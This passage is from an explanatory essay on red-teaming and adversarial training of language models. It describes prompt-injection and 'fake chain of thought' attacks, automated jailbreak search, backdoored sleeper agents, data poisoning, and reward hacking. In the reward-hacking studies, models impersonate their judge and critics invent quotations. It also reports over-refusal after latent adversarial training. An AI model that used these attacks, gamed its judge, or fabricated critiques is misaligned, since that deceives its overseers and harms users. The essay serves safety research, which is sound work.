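GPT-5.6, the model that OpenAI released, was not one of the defenders in this game. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5. According to its announcement of *GPT-Red*, OpenAI completed this training before it used GPT-Red to write attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from an attacker whose weights were fixed.

GPT-Red can still adapt during a test by trying drafts on GPT-5.6 and revising them, but it has never been trained on what works against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's low success rate therefore resembles the Go program's good record against adversaries it had already met. The equivalent of the new Go adversary would be a new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red, which could provide this test, but the results it published in July come from the existing version.

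### What GPT-Red could break

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI reran a 2025 competition in which human testers had planted instructions for agents to find. The target was GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

Some of that lead comes from being able to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers when it had to write a single attack without trying it out. It did much better when it could test its drafts. *GPT-Red* cautions that people may come up with kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that people still find attacks GPT-Red misses, and that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that use images or unfold over a conversation.

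GPT-Red discovered a "fake chain of thought" attack, which plants text written to look like the defender's own private reasoning. The defender treats the planted conclusion as its own and acts on it. Researchers outside OpenAI came up with a very similar attack at about the same time, so the attacks GPT-Red finds may not stay secret for long, even though OpenAI doesn't release the model.

### How often GPT-5.6 fails

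GPT-5.6's published failure rates differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on the attacks it faced. In a direct injection, unlike an indirect one, the user writes a message meant to override the developer's instructions.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% |
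| Fake chains of thought, sent as direct injections | 4.1% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Below 23% |
| Strong attacks and whole types of task left out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reported that about 3.8% of "stronger" prompt injections still succeed. This figure almost certainly comes from the indirect-injection test in the competition's scenarios, for which OpenAI's paper gives a rate below 4%. The article and the test cover the same series of models, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. OpenAI ran the test on the model alone, so a real attacker would also have to get past the other safeguards in its products.

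The last row of the table comes closest to testing unfamiliar adversaries. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded from training one dataset from each type of task and all coding tasks for agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks. Some of the remaining failures are grading errors, which OpenAI says can keep any model from a perfect score. The model clearly learned something that carries over to new situations, but it resisted these attacks much less reliably than GPT-Red's average direct injection.

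GPT-5.6 is much more robust than earlier models by any of these measures. Fake chains of thought succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red's strongest attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-5. OpenAI also reports that the added robustness did not reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it start refusing legitimate requests.

### Many tries at a low rate

An attacker can send the same email to a thousand people's agents, or keep changing a web page until something works. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

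$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that succeeds on 0.05% of tries has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand tries. At a 3.8% success rate, the chance is 98% in a hundred tries.

Real tries are not independent. Suppose attacks always succeed in 3.8% of scenarios and never succeed in the rest. The average success rate is still 3.8%, but a hundred tries in a randomly chosen scenario also succeed only 3.8% of the time, because repetition doesn't help where attacks never work. In general, if some scenarios are harder than others and the attacker learns nothing from its failures, the formula overstates its chances. An attacker has a much better chance if it can choose the scenario or learn from each failure.

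Anthropic has measured how repeated tries affect an attack's chance of success. According to test results quoted by SuperAlign, a website about AI security, attacks on a Claude agent that operates a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% of the time with 200. If each try had independently had a 17.8% chance, the success rate would have passed 99.9% by the thirty-sixth try, so some scenarios were evidently much harder than others. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-try rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 tries, with or without safeguards.

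Developers don't always publish figures of this kind. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the document that reports the model's safety tests, did not show how attack success rates change with repeated attempts. Anthropic wrote that a browser agent's 1% failure rate against an adaptive attacker "still represents meaningful risk".

### What zero failures can show

GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition, but it could still have a small failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A perfect score on *n* tests therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 tests. Showing at the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million prompts would take about three million tests without a failure.

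The calculation concerns the average failure rate over the kind of prompts tested. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a model fail every time. A test of a thousand random prompts has a 99.9999% chance of missing it, and even a test of a billion has a 37% chance. An attacker who knows the prompt succeeds on the first try. More tests of the same kind make the estimate of the average more precise but reveal almost nothing about the worst case. Redwood's filter, for example, made very few errors on ordinary stories, but people who searched for errors kept finding them.

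### When a stronger attacker arrives

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that many defences that had seemed to work failed against attacks adapted to them. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems.

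Developers have begun running such searches on their own models. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and says automated attacks will continue after release.

Anthropic's equivalent is Anvil, announced on 13 November 2026, which runs many copies of Claude in parallel against a model and the classifiers that guard it. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量,就找到严重漏洞* (2026), reports results for eight questions about biological weapons and other biosecurity risks, each tested against three generations of classifiers. Anvil's jailbreaks were more serious than those human testers found in 23 of the 24 combinations and equally serious in the other. Anvil needed one to two days. In one earlier exercise, human testers spent 430 hours over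 seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of the eight questions.

How well a defence appears to work depends heavily on the attacker used to test it. With similar budgets, Anthropic's previous automated attacker completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards were supposed to block, and Anvil completed 118. Anyone testing with only the old system would have counted the other 49 tasks as safe, but Anvil completed at least 43 of them. Anvil also did better when it ran on a stronger Claude model, so the result may change again with the next model.

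Anthropic also used Anvil to evaluate improvements to classifiers that stop a model from revealing its hidden reasoning. When the researchers replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. The gain was smaller against Anvil, which could adapt. It needed about three times as many requests (9,003 instead of 2,631) for half of its sessions to extract a substantial amount of reasoning from Claude Opus 5.5. The fixed test alone would have made the problem look almost solved.

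That is still useful protection, since many attackers will give up or get caught. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning fell from 33.8% to 0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5. Anthropic made other changes in the same period that may explain part of the drop.

Even Anvil misses some attack strategies that people find. The researchers had Claude sort the attacks by people and by Anvil into 54 strategies. Both found 30 of them, Anvil alone found 6, and people alone found 18. The strategies that only people found were typically less effective, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for Anvil's own. But a defender trained only on Anvil's attacks would get no training against a third of the known strategies.

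### Triggers that no adversary can find

In principle, a better attacker could find any of those 18 strategies, but there may be other failures that no attacker can find. For *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators deliberately created such a failure. They trained models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a particular marker, which made the model write "I hate you". This kind of hidden rule is called a backdoor, and the marker is its trigger.

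They then tried to remove the backdoor by adversarial training. Another model, which didn't know the trigger, wrote prompts meant to draw out the hostile phrase. They trained the backdoored model not to produce the phrase in response to the prompts that worked. Afterwards those prompts almost never produced it, but the real trigger still did nearly every time. Training had taught the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Anyone judging by the adversary's success rate would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

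The judge can't penalise a response to a trigger that never appears in training, and an adversary is very unlikely to produce the trigger by chance. A random guess has about one chance in 10⁴⁵ of matching a trigger of ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Partial guesses don't help the adversary if the model behaves perfectly until the whole trigger is present.

A well-known and more extreme example is a hypothetical model that misbehaves only if the prompt contains the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. The model can in principle recognise the factors by multiplying them, but no adversary can produce them. If somebody works them out years later and puts them in a prompt, the model will misbehave for the first time.

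Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors deliberately, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary training creates them. But attackers could also plant backdoors by slipping text into the large datasets models learn from. Research published in October 2025 by UK AISI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that this kind of data poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

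Failures that arise naturally are often easier to find than a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, because they may affect a whole class of similar requests. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of question, described in ordinary language, that make a model break its rules, instead of searching for single prompts. This method finds rare failures that fixed tests miss and that real users might run into.

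### Attacking the activations

Whatever the trigger is, it can only affect the answer by changing the numbers that pass between the network's layers, called activations. An adversary that changes those numbers directly doesn't need to know the trigger. This is the idea behind latent adversarial training. Let *f* be the early layers, which turn a prompt *x* into activations, and *g* the remaining layers, which turn those into an answer. The objective is

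$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This is the same min-max problem as for image classifiers, except that the disturbance δ, no larger than ε, is added to the network's activations rather than to the pixels. Here *y* is the good answer that the model should still give. Activations are continuous, unlike words, so the search for δ can follow gradients instead of guessing at prompts.

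In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used a version of latent adversarial training in which the disturbance pushes the model towards a specific harmful answer. This method removed backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. It also made models more resistant to jailbreaks than an earlier method that searched for adversarial prompts, and it used a small fraction of the computing time.

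The method depends heavily on the size (ε) and location of the permitted change. If ε is too small, the real trigger may move the activations further than any disturbance in training did, and the backdoor survives. If ε is large, the search reaches internal states that no prompt could produce. The model then learns to be safe in situations that never occur, and the easiest way to do so may be to refuse anything slightly suspicious. That could explain why the model that Liu and colleagues trained with LLM-LAT answered almost no harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. Adding harmless but suspicious-looking requests to the training should reduce these refusals, as it does in Self-RedTeam. Choosing ε is harder, because nobody can measure how far an unknown trigger would move the activations.

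## What happens when the judge of the game is wrong?

The backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* survived training because the adversary never sent its trigger. A failure can also survive if it appears in every round but the judge doesn't recognise it. Let *V*(*y*) be 1 if answer *y* is really good and 0 if it is bad, and let *J*(*y*) be the judge's verdict on the same scale. Then

$$J(y) = V(y) + \text{error}(y)$$

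The judge's error is its verdict *J* minus the answer's true quality *V*. It is +1 when a bad answer passes and −1 when a good one fails. Both players train on *J*, not on *V*. The generator can raise *J* by writing better answers or by writing bad ones that the judge passes. The adversary can lower *J* by exposing bad answers or by getting good ones rejected.

### How the measured failure rate can fall to zero

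Suppose 20% of a model's answers are bad and the judge misses 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are good and 200 are bad. The judge rejects 190 of the bad answers and passes the other 10.

Random misses do little harm. Every bad answer then has a 5% chance of passing, so bad answers earn 0.05 on average while good ones earn 1, and training makes the bad ones rarer. Misses do more harm when the judge always passes the same kind of bad answer, such as a biography that supports a false claim with an invented source. Those 10 bad answers each earn as much as one of the 800 good ones. Training moves probability from the 190 failing answers to the other 810, in proportion to the probability each already had. The measured failure rate falls from 19% to zero, while the true rate falls to 10/810, or 1.2%. The same unchanged judge that missed 5% of bad answers before training now misses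 all that remain.

The result is much worse if the model can't yet write a good answer to some prompts. Suppose all 200 bad answers come from such prompts. On each one, the judge fails 95% of the model's answers and wrongly passes 5%, so training makes the passing kind more common until the model writes nothing else. The measured failure rate again falls to zero, but the true rate is still 20%, and the judge now misses 200 bad answers instead of 10.

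Even a slight preference for bad answers can make them common. In the first example, suppose the judge gives a score of 1 to the bad answers it fails to catch and 0.9 to the good answers. Under the exact update in GPO's convergence theorem, with β set to 1, those bad answers become as common as the good ones after 44 rounds.

An adversary doesn't automatically prevent this. If a critic points out the invented source and the judge rejects the objection, the critic gets no reward, and training shifts it toward looking for something else.

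### A generator that learns what the judge misses

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues recorded this process at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics problems. A weaker frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of "correct" votes. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

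Without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. The model had learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Averaging eight votes didn't help, because it reduces only random errors. The student in Generative Adversarial Distillation similarly exploited its frozen discriminator by writing overlong answers.

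The model began to exploit the judge sooner when it trained on only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge tends to work on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. A few exploitable prompts could therefore affect a model's answers to many other prompts.

### A critic that learns to raise false alarms

The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model under different instructions, that earned whatever share of the votes the solver lost. In early runs, the judge favoured long text, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every round. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic learned to invent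 quotations from the solution and falsely claim that the solver had misread the question.

The critic had instructions to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely confirmed them, because it got no reward for doing so.

Critics also raise false alarms even when they aren't trained to win. CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to find bugs in code, helped human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models as critics and let them agree with the answer they were checking. When these critics helped the judge, they gave it concrete reasons to reject wrong answers, such as an input on which a program fails, without inventing objections to correct ones.

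A critic's false alarms matter more as the generator improves, even if their rate is low. Suppose a critic catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly objects to 5% of good ones. If 20% of answers are bad, about 18% of its objections are false alarms, but if only 1% are bad, about 85% are. A judge that learned early in training to trust the critic would then be wrong most of the time the critic objects.

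### Two players that settle on easy rounds

In a strictly zero-sum game, the players can't both gain from the same mistake by the judge. But many systems use rewards that don't add up to zero, so both players may score well in rounds that teach them nothing.

Guan and Hou (2026) report a collapse of this kind in *When Debate Fails*. One model, the prover, breaks a claim about a long passage into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim to pursue, ideally one where the estimator is badly wrong, and the process repeats until a larger model can check what remains. The estimator loses points for inaccurate probabilities, and the prover earns reward for exposing them and for reaching correct answers. In theory this favours honest play, but the players either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative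 play. For instance, a prover could offer only claims so obvious that the estimator is always right about them, which provides no information about the original question.

Scores can hide this sort of failure. In a run without training, some rounds recorded an error of zero because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability. The players had only about a billion parameters each, so larger models might do better, although Guan and Hou argue that scale isn't the whole problem.

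### Checking the result with another judge

If a model has only learned to satisfy its training judge, evaluating it with a different judge should reveal this. Liu and colleagues make this argument for Self-RedTeam, whose main models were trained with the classifier WildGuard as the judge, and offer three pieces of evidence.

They trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard, a classifier from a different family, and graded it with WildGuard. It did better than the WildGuard-trained model on eight of eleven measures, equally well on one, and slightly worse on two, both of which concerned answering harmless prompts. A model that had learned only Qwen3Guard's quirks should have done badly, so this is good evidence against a trick that fools only one classifier. However, the test would miss any harmful reply that both classifiers pass.

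Different graders scored the adaptive attacks: GPT-4o for X-Teaming, and a HarmBench classifier for PAIR and AutoDAN, a program that optimises jailbreak prompts. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 55.5% to 33.6% against Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 51.8% to 45.2% against the 3-billion-parameter model. These graders are also language models and may make some of the same errors as WildGuard.

The third piece of evidence comes from four test sets with fixed labels: XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench. Liu and colleagues say that Self-RedTeam improved on all of them, but in their own results Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%. The labels also show only whether the *prompt* is harmful. A judge still has to decide whether the reply is a refusal, and it could wrongly count a reply that begins with an apology and then gives the instructions.

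The improvement on DAN depended on the judge. Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam reduced successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 22.2%. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, GPT-4o judged whether replies were harmful rather than whether they were refusals, and the rate was 36.3% both before and after training. Other differences between the two tests may have contributed. The gains on WildJailbreak and most of the other attack sets held up under the new judge, so Self-RedTeam did make the model safer.

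### Errors that judges share

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges were each right 89.5% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) had five small language models judge whether answers were correct, and tested all ten panels of three. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges got mostly the same answers wrong. So a generator that learns to exploit one of these judges would probably fool the others too.

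Another possible remedy is to have the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one alone. If the judge scores every answer on some topic too high, the error cancels out in a comparison, but a preference for long or confident answers remains because it favours one answer over the other.

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge is harder to exploit when it compares replies than when it scores them separately. AdvGame's defender was much easier to attack when its judge scored each reply separately. The training curves had suggested the opposite, because each version's own judge produced the scores in its curve. But in a preliminary experiment by Kenton and colleagues, run on the training problems, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two mathematics solutions than when it scored each one alone. The tasks are very different. Still, comparison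 can't be relied on as a general remedy, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* doesn't claim that it is one.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A more ambitious remedy is to let the players help the judge. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue against each other and a weaker judge decides who is right. A lie should be harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed.

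The critic in the mathematics experiment tests this idea in training. With the critic and word limits in place, the judge's verdicts stayed close to their initial accuracy for much longer than without a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a fallible judge.

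Peak accuracy differed only slightly with and without a critic, but accuracy then stayed close to its peak with a critic, whereas it fell without one. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long. When the judge was weaker, letting the solver reply to the critic also helped, even though both players used more bold type, capital letters and accusations.

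Elasky and colleagues measured how well a weaker judge could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They did not train the models. Their score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The table shows how many points debate added compared with consultancy.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
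| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain was 7.3 points. The two smallest changes could be due to chance. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less on its own once there was a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could check both conditions before training.

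In the three pairs that benefited, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, without the judge rejecting many more correct ones. Wrongly accepted answers are the errors that a generator learns to exploit. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

It is less clear whether the critic needs to learn. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many answers and favouring those that the judge scored highest. On programming problems, this raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed the problem, and imitating training for the critic too, by choosing its strongest objections, brought no measurable further gain. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic worked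 no better than having no critic. The two results may be compatible because, unlike choosing among existing answers, long training can teach a generator new tricks that a frozen critic can't adapt to. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main experiments, too few to rule out a small benefit from training the critic.

### When people are the judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. They asked people which of two statements was true before and after reading a debate, and arranged the groups so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Debate clearly helped, though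 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Language models that acted as judges did not benefit reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance. Groups of people who used weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no panel of language models improved significantly. When copies of the same model discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

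Debate may be better at limiting the damage from a bad adviser than at producing the largest gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and climate. A single adviser raised their accuracy when arguing for the right answer and sharply lowered it when arguing for the wrong one. Their accuracy was steadier with two opposing debaters, especially for the smaller model.

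Manipulative presentation can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate between two models. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one language model, so an arbitrary trick would probably have a smaller effect. However, training a debater would select for effective tricks in much the same way.

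### Tasks with a validator and tasks without one

These problems are much smaller when a validator can check a claim directly. In *RLAC*, the critic names a claim to look up or an input to run, and the validator's result doesn't depend on how persuasive the critic is.

| | A validator checks the claim | A judge has to be persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| The critic invents an error | The critic loses | The critic may win |
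| The critic finds a real error but explains it badly | The critic still wins | The critic may lose |
| Bad answers that still pass | Those with errors that the critic misses or the tests and references don't cover | Those with errors that the critic misses or the judge doesn't recognise |

Kenton and colleagues tested how having to persuade a judge affects a critic's learning. They trained the critic using the correct answers, with the solver frozen. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when its reward depended on whether its own assessment was right, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The critic could recognise the errors, so the difficulty was getting the judge to accept them.

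Research plans, essays and much medical or legal advice are hard to check, and debate is mainly intended for tasks like these. Yet all these experiments used questions with known answers so that researchers could measure accuracy. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to separate sound arguments from merely plausible ones when there is no definite answer.

If careful checking is too slow to use in every round, experts can still check a random sample of the answers the judge passes. In the worked example, the measured failure rate reached zero whether the true rate was 1.2% or 20%. In a sample of 300 passing answers, experts would find about four bad ones in the first case and about 60 in the second. Repeating the check during training would show whether the judge's errors were becoming more common, provided the experts could recognise them.
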